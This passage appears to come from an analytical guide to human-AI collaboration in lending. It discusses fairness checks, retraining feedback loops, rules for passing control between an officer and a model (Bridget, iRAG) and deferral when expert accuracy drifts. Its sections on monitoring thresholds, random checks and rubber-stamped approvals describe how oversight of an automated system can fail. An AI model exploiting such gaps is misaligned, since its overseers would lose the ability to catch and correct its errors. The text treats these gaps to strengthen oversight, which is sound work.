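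To close the gap without changing the total number of approvals, she would have to reject six of the men she approved and approve six of the women she rejected. Both rates would then be 60%. If all twelve changes concern applicants with high debts, none of the 20 men with high debts gets a loan, while 15 of the 30 women do. Many of those men will have a near-twin among the women, so meeting the group check creates the conflicts that the equal-treatment check is meant to prevent. Getting the gap below 0.10 would still take eight changes.

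The standard behind this score is demographic parity. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that it can require approving unqualified applicants when one group has a smaller share of qualified ones. An alternative, equality of opportunity, compares approval rates only among the qualified. If everyone the officer approved would repay and everyone she rejected would default, she has approved every creditworthy man and woman, so she meets this second standard without changing any decisions.

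Equality of opportunity is harder to measure in lending because it requires outcomes for rejected applicants too. The discrimination score needs only the officer's decisions and the applicants' groups, so a program can calculate it at any time. But the score can't separate prejudice from a real difference in the applicants' finances. A builder should at least calculate it within bands of debt and income as well as overall, and ask the bank's lawyers which of those features may justify a gap.

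### Results with simulated users

Mazzoni and colleagues compared Frank with plain skeptical learning on three data sets. Adult contains US census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. The third, HR, contains personnel records. Each run covered 2,000 cases, and they repeated every run ten times.

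They simulated five kinds of user:

- The real expert always gives the recorded answer.
- The absent-minded expert knows the answers but sometimes slips.
- The coin-tosser labels cases at random.
- The Bayesian user chooses labels by estimating probabilities.
- The similarity user copies the labels of similar past cases.

Each user accepted every suggestion, declined every suggestion or responded at random. The main score is the share of final decisions that match the recorded answers.

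Frank helped weak users. On HR, a user who responded to suggestions at random scored 0.82 with Frank and 0.70 with plain skeptical learning, a difference of 240 decisions in 2,000. Random responses contain no information about the right answers, so the improvement must have come from elsewhere, most likely the supervisor's rules.

On Adult, a perfect expert who declined every suggestion did worse with Frank, scoring 0.83 compared with 1.00 under plain skeptical learning. The simulated users relabeled cases for the group check even when they were set to decline suggestions. When the researchers ran that check alone, it lowered the expert's score to 0.84, so 320 of 2,000 correct answers became wrong. The loan table shows how this can happen. If the recorded answers differ between groups, an expert who gives those answers has to change some of them to bring the groups' rates closer together.

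The supervisor's rule did even more damage on COMPAS. Used alone, it lowered the perfect expert's score from 1.00 to 0.65. Because COMPAS has only two labels, this means the rule replaced 700 right answers with wrong ones. Mazzoni and colleagues switched the rule off for COMPAS in the main comparison, so those results don't include its effect. A bank should test every proposed rule on old loans with known outcomes before allowing it to override anyone.

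The researchers also tested whether explanations made the simulated users accept more suggestions. On Adult, the Bayesian user's acceptance rate rose from about 52% to 94%, but its accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The similarity user accepted fewer suggestions when Frank explained them. Because the researchers programmed how each user responds to an explanation, these figures don't predict how people would react. They do show that explanations can raise the acceptance rate without improving accuracy, so a builder can't judge explanations by that rate.

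### How accepting every suggestion ruined a perfect expert

Most surprisingly, under plain skeptical learning, without Frank's extra checks, a perfect expert who accepted every suggestion scored 0.74 on Adult and 0.52 on COMPAS. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 0.75 and 0.50, so the expert's correct first answers added almost nothing to the score. Users who always accepted suggestions ended up with similar scores whatever their skill.

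A model trained on its own accepted suggestions could produce this collapse. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 applicants deserve a loan and 250 do not, and that the officer's first answer is always right. An early model, trained on only a few decisions, approves 720 of the good applicants and 100 of the bad ones, so it disagrees with her on 130 applications. If the program questions every disagreement and she always switches to the model's answer, her final decisions are 87% correct, the same as the model's.

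The 100 bad applicants then enter the training data labeled "approve". The program has discarded her original rejections, which would have been the most useful labels for training because they were for the cases the model got wrong. Rejections now make up 18% of the data instead of 25%, so the updated model is more likely to approve the next applicant of this kind.

By accepting the model's predictions, she also distorts the skepticism score. Every prediction by the model became final, so its empirical accuracy is 1 for both labels. Only 150 of her 250 rejections became final, so her empirical accuracy for "reject" is 0.60, although all 250 were right. The next time she rejects a bad applicant, the program will be even more likely to question her. If most of the model's errors continue to favour the more common label, the model will drift towards giving everyone that label.

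The models' accuracy on unseen cases partly supports this explanation. The model reached 0.83 on Adult and 0.69 on COMPAS when the perfect expert declined every suggestion, but only 0.66 and 0.52 when the expert accepted them all. But a model that always gave the most common answer on Adult would get 0.75, well above 0.66. If the unseen cases had the same mix of labels, some of the models must have done worse than that, perhaps because early errors in the other direction also reinforced themselves.

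#### When retraining improves a model and when it doesn't

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, analyse this kind of feedback in general. They plot the quality of people's decisions with a model's help against the quality of the model alone. If people improve on the model's answers, the next model learns from these better decisions and quality rises with each round, whereas quality falls if people make the answers worse. The process stops at a stable point, where people's decisions with the model's help are exactly as good as the model's own.

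A person who accepts everything the model suggests is at a stable point from the start, however poor the model is. In theory, quality then stays the same, because Sühr and colleagues assume for simplicity that each new model learns the previous decisions perfectly. A real model learns them imperfectly, and a person who never corrects it can't make up for the resulting loss of quality.

Real people are rarely so passive. Sühr and colleagues had 1,408 participants each solve ten knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Participants saw suggestions from models of varying quality and improved on them at many quality levels. Some submitted solutions that were worse than the suggestion, although comparing the two was fairly easy. Paying participants for better solutions had no detectable effect. From these results, the researchers estimated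 that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the best possible value.

Bad suggestions are harder to catch in loan decisions than in the knapsack game, because a player can add up the values to see which solution is better, while a loan officer can't quickly find out whether an applicant will repay.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a small amount of independent judgement can be enough. In a simplified version of his model, each retraining produces

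next model = *a* × the officer's independent judgement + *b* × current model

where the models' outputs and her judgement are numbers, such as the probability of approval. If she accepts every suggestion and the program questions every disagreement, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. The next model is then a copy of the current one and can't learn anything from her.

Now suppose the program makes no suggestions on a random fifth of applications. Then *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, and the gap between the model and her independent judgement shrinks by a fifth with each retraining. After ten rounds, about 11% of the original gap remains. The bank already needs this sample to measure her consistency, and it also keeps the model from being trained only on decisions that its own suggestions influenced.

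The real recovery would be slower than in Hardt's calculation, which assumes unlimited new data in each round and ignores earlier decisions, while an incremental model carries them forward. The builder could also train on the officer's first labels instead of her final ones, which would preserve her independent judgement in every case, but also her lapses. Neither remedy corrects a policy that was wrong to begin with.

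### Whether compulsory checks still help the person

A check the officer can't refuse may improve her decisions without making them more consistent. The supervisor's rule makes her follow written policy, and the equal-treatment check makes her treat like applicants alike. Both are forms of consistency, but neither holds her to her own usual way of weighing an application. Meeting the group check's target would have made the officer in the loan table less consistent, because she already approved men and women at the same rate within each level of debt. A bank may have good legal or moral reasons to set such a target, but it should present the target as its own requirement, not as a reminder of the officer's standards.

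Compulsory checks also stop the officer from acting on information that the program lacks. If the rule rejects everyone whose debt payments exceed 60% of income, it will reject an applicant who is about to clear most of her debts by selling a house. Even if the officer has seen the signed contract of sale and approves the application, the rule overrides that decision.

Rules and fairness targets also complicate the model's training, because once they have changed some labels, a model trained on the final decisions no longer predicts what the officer would decide. The program should store her first label, the final label and the check that changed it. It should also leave out forced changes when it calculates her empirical accuracy. Otherwise, every clash with a supervisor's rule will make her look less reliable and lead to more questions about unrelated cases.

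#### Refusals, hard stops and a second signature

Checks that people can refuse do little if people routinely refuse them. Hospital software, for example, warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts were irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors were careless. But stricter alerts can cause harm, and the review describes a nearly compulsory one, called a "hard stop", that delayed important treatment for some patients.

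*Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that a Saudi hospital system adopted after a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all bypassed the same allergy alert and a patient was harmed. A doctor who orders a drug to which the patient has had a severe reaction must now either cancel the order or send it to a second prescriber, who can reject it or sign to approve it. Approval automatically adds an order for an emergency kit in case the patient reacts.

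The designers limited the rule to orders for a drug with the same ingredient as the one that caused the reaction, because broader matches would have interrupted many safe prescriptions. The design is promising, but Abu Esba and colleagues planned two years of monitoring and reported no results on patient safety.

A bank could use the same arrangement for its supervisor's rules. An officer who wants to approve the applicant with the house sale would send the file to a colleague, who could read the contract and sign. An officer acting in bad faith would have to persuade a second person. The arrangement takes staff time and works only if the colleague reads the file independently, so the bank should reserve it for rules that are rarely broken and expensive to break.

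#### Showing the bias and leaving the decision to the person

For group fairness, a gentler option is to show people evidence of bias and let them decide what to do about it. Daish and colleagues tested this with 48 people in the United States who had no special expertise in parole. Participants decided whether to parole fictional candidates. The researchers built the candidates' profiles from COMPAS records so that the same criminal histories appeared equally often for each sex and for Black and white candidates.

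Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI system's supposed racial bias. The researchers generated the recommendations and charts artificially, so that good and bad advice appeared equally often for every group. Average accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

The average gap between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole was smallest with the chart, which Daish and colleagues interpret as an improvement in fairness. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The researchers measured the size of each participant's gap regardless of its direction, and such gaps shrink by chance as the number of decisions grows. A person with no bias at all who tossed a coin for each candidate would produce nearly the same figures:

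| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap in the study | Average gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues reported that a simulation run before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. The coin-toss figures are hard to reconcile with that result, and they make the study weak evidence that the charts changed anything. A fair test would give participants the same number of decisions in each condition.

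### When the "correct" answers are biased

The perfect expert's loss from using Frank is real only if the recorded answers are right. A defender of the group check can argue that those answers are wrong and that moving away from them may be an improvement.

Evidence from COMPAS partly supports this reply. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out, analyses of the COMPAS algorithm used rearrest within two years as a proxy for whether a defendant had reoffended. Someone who commits a crime and escapes arrest counts as law-abiding. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will appear more likely to reoffend than people in another group who behave the same way.

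The case is less clear for Adult, where the expert lost 0.17. Its labels record what people earned, and an expert who says that a woman earned less than $50,000 may be right. If pay was unfair, the labels would be a poor guide to what she should earn or whether she deserves a loan, but the simulated users were only answering a question about what she did earn.

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) supports the general point with a proof that, for biased data, there are always ideal distributions of cases on which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate. The same classifier can appear to lose accuracy when researchers test it on the biased data. The proof does not show that a particular bank's applicants follow one of these ideal distributions.

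*ABCFair* (2024) tests several fairness methods on school performance data that has both biased and unbiased labels. The researchers trained the methods on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when judged by those labels but more accurate when judged by the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased labels. This is direct evidence that a measured loss of accuracy can turn out to be a gain, though it comes from a single data set.

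Even if the records are biased, equalising approval rates may not help the people who suffered from the bias. Suppose six of the 22 women the officer rejected would have repaid their loans. If she approves six of the 22 at random, she will on average approve only 1.6 of those who would repay, and the other 4.4 approvals will go to women who default. The score improves by the same amount whichever women she picks.

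The Frank experiments can't settle the matter, because they measured accuracy only against the recorded answers. A bank can gather better evidence by having several experienced officers read a sample of rejected applications with the applicant's sex removed. It can also approve a small random sample of borderline rejections and see who repays. If the women's rejections contain more mistakes than the men's, the bank may find the cause in those files, such as the officer treating maternity leave as a gap in employment. It can then correct that error directly in its rules and in the stored labels.

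## Passing control between the person and the machine

With skeptical learning and Frank's checks, the loan officer still decides every application, even once the model predicts her labels almost perfectly. The machine could then take over the routine applications, but the bank needs rules for when it may start, which applications it must return to her, and when it must stop. Mazzoni and colleagues proposed such rules in Bridget, published in 2025 at HHAI, a conference on hybrid human-AI systems.

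### Bridget's rules for each phase

Bridget starts in the human-in-command phase with ordinary skeptical learning. The machine takes command only when three conditions hold:

1. The officer has decided more than a set number of applications while the model learned from her.
2. The model's average fading empirical accuracy, which gives recent decisions more weight, is above a threshold.
3. The officer agrees to make the machine the main decision-maker.

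Bridget has no separately trained rule for deferring. Mazzoni and colleagues assume that a model that meets the first two conditions approximates the officer well, so they use its scores to decide what to return.

In the machine-in-command phase, the program calculates a belief score for each application, which is the first half of the skepticism score:

belief = confidence in the label × fading empirical accuracy on that label

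If belief is below a threshold β, the officer decides the application herself. Suppose β is 0.75 and the model would approve one application and reject another, each with a confidence of 0.85. If its fading accuracy is 0.92 on "approve" and 0.80 on "reject", the belief scores are 0.78 and 0.68, so the machine approves the first application and returns the second. Belief can't exceed accuracy, so once accuracy on "reject" falls below 0.75, the machine has to return every application it would reject, however confident the model is. To explain why an application was returned, the program can show the officer others on which the model's confidence was similarly low.

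Bridget also returns some applications to the officer at random when belief is high, to guard against over-reliance. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, accepts the machine's label if the number is below β, and otherwise calls the officer. With β at 0.75, she checks a quarter of the confident decisions. Because β is also the threshold for high belief, a bank that raises it to 0.9 to be more careful gets more call backs for doubtful applications, but the rate of random checks drops from 25% to 10%. A builder should set the threshold and the rate of random checks separately.

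While the machine is in command, the model learns only from applications that the officer decides. This keeps it from training on its own unreviewed labels. That kind of feedback can ruin a model when a person accepts every suggestion.

Bridget warns the officer that the machine may have become unreliable if low belief has caused more than a set number of call backs, or if the average fading accuracy has dropped below a threshold. The officer then decides whether to take command again. The limit applies to the total number of call backs, so any long enough phase will eventually trigger a warning. If 5% of applications have low belief and the limit is 50, the warning comes after about 1,000 applications even if nothing has changed. A limit on the share of call backs among the last 200 applications would avoid this.

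Mazzoni and colleagues reported no experiment with Bridget, so their paper provides no evidence that these rules work or where to set the thresholds.

### How fading empirical accuracy works

Researchers who test models on continuous streams of data used fading before Bridget did. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) recommends it because the errors a model makes early on, when it has had little training, otherwise lower its score long after it has improved.

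Fading multiplies the weight of every earlier result by a decay factor each time a new result arrives. With a decay of 0.9, the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. The score is the total weight of the agreements divided by the total weight of all the results. Suppose that the model agreed with the officer's final decision on two applications and then disagreed on a third:

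(0.81 + 0.9) / (0.81 + 0.9 + 1) = 1.71 / 2.71 = 0.63

Ordinary empirical accuracy would be 2/3, or 0.67. The faded score is lower because the disagreement is the most recent result. The program doesn't need to store the history. It can keep the top and bottom of the fraction as running totals, then multiply both by 0.9 at each new result and add the new values.

Bridget's printed formula divides by the number of past cases, which is even more damaging here than for ordinary empirical accuracy. With a decay of 0.9, the weights never add up to more than 10, so after 1,000 applications a perfect model would score at most 0.01 and the machine could never take command.

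The decay factor determines how many results the score effectively covers. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), this number is 1/(1 − decay), or 10 results at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. A lower decay factor makes the score respond faster but also makes it noisier. At 0.9, once the score has settled, each new result moves it a tenth of the way towards 1 or 0, so one disagreement lowers a score of 0.85 to 0.77. If the model's true rate of agreement is 85%, the score is typically about 8 points too high or too low by chance. At 0.99 the typical error is about 2.5 points, but the score takes ten times as long to reflect a real change.

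### iRAG: observer, contestant and deputy

*Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) was the first paper to test control transfers based on fading accuracy. Its program, iRAG, stores each question with the person's final answer. For a new question, it retrieves up to five similar past questions with their answers and adds them to a language model's prompt. The store starts empty and grows with every decision, so iRAG adapts to the person without changing the model's parameters. If the retrieved decisions don't contain enough evidence, the model abstains.

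Since the answers are free text, a second call to the language model judges whether the assistant's answer covers the person's. The result goes into the fading accuracy, which controls three states:

| State | What the assistant does | When it moves up | When it moves down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Drafts an answer that the person doesn't see | Score above 0.70 after at least 30 comparisons | – |
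| Contestant | Shows its answer and the past decisions behind it whenever it disagrees | Score above 0.80 | Score below 0.55 |
| Deputy | Answers alone and asks the person when it abstains | – | Score below 0.55 after the person flags an error, or the person takes control back |

The observer state prevents a new model from flagging disagreements with the person too early, which is a risk in skeptical learning. However, iRAG has no skepticism score, so in the contestant state it flags every disagreement.

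#### Why promotion and demotion need separate thresholds

Suppose a bank used a single threshold of 0.80 and a decay of 0.9. If a machine with a score of 0.81 disagrees with the officer once, its score drops to 0.73 and it loses command. After three agreements, its score is back at 0.80 and it regains command. The officer would repeatedly gain and lose control even though the machine's quality had not changed, and she might not know which of them was responsible for the next application.

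*Eureka* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents for scientific research, also describes how small errors in an estimate can make a system switch back and forth when promotion and demotion share a threshold. Control engineers prevent this with hysteresis, a higher threshold for switching on than for switching off. If the bank promotes at 0.80 and demotes at 0.55, a machine at 0.81 loses command only after four disagreements in a row. The other usual remedy, according to *Adaptive Control* (2024), is a minimum time between switches. A bank could require at least 200 applications before each promotion, but it shouldn't delay demotions, because that would keep a failing machine in command.

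A wide gap between the thresholds also delays demotion, especially when the memory is long. Mazzoni and Failla used a decay of 0.99861, which halves a result's weight after about 500 newer ones. Once the score has settled, a deputy at 0.80 would need about 270 consecutive flagged errors to fall below 0.55. So a builder has to choose the decay and the thresholds together, and should work out before launch how many errors a demotion would take.

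### The simulation with 2,000 support tickets

Mazzoni and Failla tested iRAG on 2,000 artificial customer-support tickets for a business software product, with 500 tickets in each of four quarters. In each of the last three quarters, a new release of the product changed the right answer to some questions that customers had asked before. Tickets with changed answers made up 10% of each of these quarters in one version of the data and 40% in the other.

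All the users were simulated. A "CEO" always answered correctly, a domain expert was reliable on billing, and an intern was reliable on easy tickets but gave the previous quarter's answer when a release had changed the correct one. The CEO handled the whole first quarter and the first 100 tickets of each later quarter, so that iRAG started from correct decisions and regularly received new ones. This reduced early-decision bias, in which a model learns a person's first mistakes as policy.

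The comparison program used the same language model, retrieval and CEO reviews, but had no controller. Outside the reviews, it answered every ticket on which the model didn't abstain. The simulated humans alone made errors on 11.5% of tickets at 10% drift and 17.2% at 40% drift. The error rates for the programs, in percent, were these:

| | 10% drift: all | Unchanged | Changed | 40% drift: all | Unchanged | Changed |
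|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 5.5 | 3.4 | 31.7 | 14.0 | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| iRAG, equal weight to old decisions | 5.5–5.8 | 3.2–3.5 | 34.1 | 9.5–10.4 | 2.7–3.2 | 25.5–27.1 |
| iRAG, less weight to old decisions | 7.0–7.6 | 5.5–6.1 | 25.2–26.2 | 9.6–10.5 | 3.9–5.0 | 22.9–23.3 |

At 10% drift, the controller brought no advantage. At 40% drift, every version of iRAG made fewer errors than the program without a controller in all ten repetitions. iRAG's model also made the final decision on fewer tickets, 26% to 36% compared with 60% for the program without a controller.

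The benefit of keeping people involved depends heavily on how the simulated users behaved. When iRAG acted as a contestant, it showed users its answer whenever it differed from theirs, and they accepted it only if it was correct. A disputed ticket could therefore end in an error only if the person and the model were both wrong. Real users sometimes accept bad suggestions and reject good ones, so the advantage at 40% drift is probably larger than it would be with real users.

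The CEO's 800 guaranteed correct answers also lower all the error rates. If all the errors fell on the other 1,200 tickets, the rates there were about two-thirds higher than the table shows. A rate of 9.5%, for example, would become roughly 16%. The checker that compared answers accepted every exact copy of a correct answer, but it also accepted 247 of 1,077 exact copies of answers marked wrong in the data.

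#### When forgetting helps

iRAG can forget in two places. It can give old decisions less weight when it looks for similar ones, and it can give old results less weight in the fading accuracy.

When the program retrieves past questions, it multiplies each one's similarity to the new question by a factor that halves after every 500 newer decisions. After 500 decisions, a question with a similarity of 0.95 scores about 0.47 and ranks below one that was just decided and has a similarity of only 0.75. The newer decision is the better guide if the right answer has changed in the meantime, but otherwise the program has passed over its best evidence.

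At 10% drift, forgetting old decisions in retrieval prevented 12 or 13 errors on changed tickets in each run but caused 43 to 49 extra errors on unchanged ones. At 40% drift, it prevented 16 to 23 errors and caused 18 to 26, so the total number of errors barely changed. Forgetting is therefore worthwhile only if changes are common or errors on changed cases are much more serious. A bank that knows when it changed a rule can do better by removing only the decisions made under the old rule and keeping general forgetting for unannounced changes.

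Discounting older results in the fading accuracy mainly let the model make the final decision on more tickets, another 5% to 8% of the total. This was probably because its weak early results no longer lowered its score. At 40% drift, the change raised the overall error rate by about 0.9 percentage points.

Small differences in the score determined who was in control. At 40% drift, all 20 runs with forgetting in retrieval ended with the assistant as deputy, compared with 1 of 20 without it. Yet the average final scores ranged only from 0.78 to 0.80. Mazzoni and Failla warn that such counts depend on the threshold, and that users have to choose thresholds somewhat arbitrarily.

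### Why the reliability estimate goes stale

Once the machine decides alone, the program no longer receives data on what the person would have decided. In iRAG, the score does not change when the deputy answers without review or abstains on a ticket. In the simulation runs with forgetting in retrieval, the final score was 0.80 with a standard deviation of at most 0.002, as one would expect if the score stopped changing soon after it crossed the promotion threshold.

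The deputy's score can only fall, because iRAG records the errors a person flags but not the answers they confirm. With a decay of 0.9, four flagged errors would demote a deputy no matter how many decisions it had made.

Bridget avoids this by adding every call back to the record, but most of those may be applications the model is unsure about. Suppose the model agrees with the officer on 95% of the applications it is confident about and 60% of the doubtful ones. If the program returns 100 doubtful applications and 50 random confident ones, the model will match her on about 72% of them. Its score falls towards 0.72 because the machine has taken command, even though the decisions it makes alone are as good as before. The program should therefore keep a separate score for the random checks and use it to decide whether the machine may stay in command.

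According to *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), systems that learn to defer while in use get feedback only on the option they chose. In lending, the outcomes of rejected applicants are also missing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model is retrained only on accepted applicants. Its training data contain only successes, so it moves to its most extreme setting, with no data to show that it has gone too far.

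The rate of random checks determines how long a problem can go unnoticed. Suppose the machine is confident about 200 applications a day, and its agreement with the officer drops from 95% to 85% after a large employer closes. If she checks 5% of these applications, she will have seen 100 after ten working days, with about 15 disagreements instead of the usual 5. By then the machine has decided 1,900 others alone, and the drop has affected about 190 of them. If she checks 20%, she will have seen 100 after two and a half days, and the drop will have affected about 40 of the machine's decisions.

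She should decide these applications before seeing the machine's label, or the checks will measure how willing she is to agree with it. Mixing them with the doubtful ones also helps. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that a one-sided set of returned cases can lower people's accuracy.

### Why agreement is weak evidence for autonomy

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) suggests that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, a system may be able to automate those actions safely. This is reasonable if people examine each action before approving it, but data from a widely used product suggests that they often don't.

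Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a programming assistant that used to ask for permission before most actions. Users approved 97% of these requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. These are the company's own figures, published to support its decision to replace the requests with an automated check. Still, the study suggests that a 97% approval rate is weak evidence that the approved actions were safe, even though it would pass any of the thresholds above.

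In skeptical learning, the officer also raises the model's score whenever she accepts a suggestion, even if it is wrong. An iRAG assistant that matches just over 70% of her first answers would become a deputy without improving if she accepted slightly more than a third of its other answers. In the simulation, users accepted between 34% and 56% of disputed answers, but only correct ones, so their agreement was better evidence than that of a tired officer who wants to finish the file.

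The bank can remove this distortion by scoring the model against her first answers, or by using only applications on which the program made no suggestion. Neither method detects mistakes the model has learned from her, so the bank should also test the model on old loans with known outcomes before giving the machine control.

Bridget's second condition averages the model's accuracy across labels, which can also hide a weakness on one label. A model with 0.95 on "approve" and 0.70 on "reject" averages 0.825 and passes a threshold of 0.80, although the officer would overturn three in ten of its rejections. The bank could require every label to pass separately, or let the machine approve loans but return all rejections to the officer.

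#### Testing the model against several officers

If several officers have labeled the same applications, the bank can use a stricter test. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, check whether a language model can take one person's place without reducing the agreement within a group. The test needs at least three human labels for each item. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, and three human labels for each.
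2. Calculate how well the three labels agree, using a measure that corrects for chance, as kappa does.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label and calculate the agreement again.
4. Repeat many times. The model passes if agreement stays within the permitted loss in at least 95% of the samples.

By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If the officers' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may drop by 0.04 and agreement with the model must be above 0.56. A model that has learned one officer's peculiar habits could score very highly on fading accuracy and still fail this test.

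Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 data sets. With a standard prompt, models passed the test in 35% of the 201 combinations tried, and with each model's best prompt, they passed in 47%. The test often needed only about 100 items. But it measures agreement, so it cannot detect a mistake that all the officers share.

### Who may change control

In Bridget, the machine needs both a good score and the officer's agreement to take command. iRAG promotes its assistant automatically once the score passes 0.80, but a person can also make it a deputy at any time, regardless of its score or how few comparisons there have been. Human authorisation is therefore an extra safeguard in Bridget, but it can bypass the other safeguards in iRAG.

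Some evidence suggests that people wouldn't agree to every promotion a score would allow. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people handed a task over completely in only 12.2% of 392 trials. Even when they reported high trust in the AI system, they kept control in 79.3% of trials, either by checking its work or by refusing its help. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegate more when they believe the system is accurate, so what the program tells the officer about the machine's record will influence her consent. The program should show her how the machine did on random checks and old loans, as well as how often she has agreed with it.

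In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), control passes from the human to the robot only if both agree, but the human can take it back without the robot's agreement. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent should still respect the limits its user has chosen as it becomes more autonomous. For example, if the officer wants to see every application above $50,000, the assistant should keep showing them to her even when a score is high.

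*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) applies the same asymmetry to each skill separately. An assistant advances on a skill only if people corrected less of its recent work than they did three review periods earlier, the current correction rate is below a limit, and a person formally approves the promotion. The program demotes it automatically if corrections rise too far or if incoming cases look too unfamiliar. A separate record for each skill suits lending, because a machine might be ready to handle car loans long before small-business loans.

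The promotion rules require a falling correction rate, so an assistant that has never needed correction would never advance, because its rate is already zero. Weber and Taneja didn't test these rules. They do recognise that a low correction rate can also come from a reviewer who has stopped checking, and they recommend periodically planting test cases to find out. At the bank, these could be old applications with a known error in the machine's proposed label.

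Claude Code uses automatic demotion. An automated check blocks actions that look risky, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. The limit of three catches a sudden failure quickly, and the limit of twenty catches problems that are spread out. A bank could use both kinds of limit, if it resets the total regularly.

A promotion should also require more evidence when an error could do more damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an AI agent proves reliable, and matching human oversight to an action's risk and how easily someone could reverse it. A bank can correct a wrongly rejected application if the applicant appeals, but it can't easily recover money it has already paid out.

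### When the officer's accuracy changes

Fading accuracy counts every disagreement against the machine, although the officer may be the one who has changed. If she gets tired after lunch and makes more mistakes, the machine's score will fall and the program will return more applications to her when she is least able to handle them.

Most versions of learning to defer have the opposite weakness of assuming that a person's accuracy never changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

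Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule depend on the expert's current accuracy. If the machine has a 90% chance of deciding an application correctly, it should pass the application to an officer at nine o'clock, when she is right 95% of the time, but keep an identical one at four o'clock if her accuracy has dropped to 85%. If she is always more accurate than the machine, or always less accurate, tracking her accuracy over time doesn't change who should decide the case.

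One version learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a working session, such as the tenth case of the day. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, and takes into account whether the expert's last checked answer was right.

In a test on small photographs, the simulated experts' accuracy changed over a session as that of three real annotators had. Both versions made the combined decisions 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than standard learning to defer did. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, the recurrent version improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain could be due to chance. The three annotators were unusual, because they were chosen from 18, out of 2,571, whose accuracy had dropped by more than 10 points during the session.

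On chest X-rays, the average score for separating patients with and without a finding (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for one simulated group of radiologists and from 0.77 to 0.81 for another. The researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' drift because the realistic amount was too small to change who should decide. Before building anything this complicated, a bank should therefore measure how much its officers' accuracy varies during the day.

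Most of the improvement came from learning the expert's usual timetable. On the photographs, removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered the recurrent version's performance by at most 0.36 points, and delayed or partly wrong feedback reduced it less. Feedback was more useful when an expert unexpectedly got worse, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points during a temporary 15-point drop in the expert's accuracy. The advantage over standard deferral shrank during these drops, in one case from 2.2 points to 0.7, and recovered afterwards.

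If the program rates the expert as unreliable, it sends her few cases. It estimates her accuracy only from those cases, so it can't detect when she recovers and may keep sending her too few. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to her just to check her accuracy. The random checks on the machine can also serve this purpose if someone later establishes the right answer. Otherwise, a disagreement shows only that either the officer or the machine was wrong. For lending, old applications with known outcomes are the most practical source of such answers.

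Fatigue may also depend on how many cases the machine has already passed to the person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) trains a program on simulated experts who warm up and then tire as they receive more cases. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% early in the session and then declines towards 70%. After the peak, each case passed to the expert leaves them slightly less able to handle the next one. The program did better than standard methods at the same workload, but only with simulated experts, whose fatigue followed the assumed curves.

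A fixed belief threshold can therefore use up the loan officer's attention too early in the day. If she can examine 40 difficult applications well in a day, the program should try to give her the 40 where her judgement is most likely to improve on the machine's. A bank that doesn't need to answer applicants immediately can collect the day's doubtful applications, rank them by how valuable her review would be, and give her the top 40. The rest can wait until the next morning or go to a colleague.

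Any such program has to record how accurate each officer is at different times of day. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use these records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only for the deferral decision. They also want experts to be able to overrule the machine when it keeps a case, since its estimate of their reliability may be wrong.

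## Over-reliance and its effect on the person's own judgement

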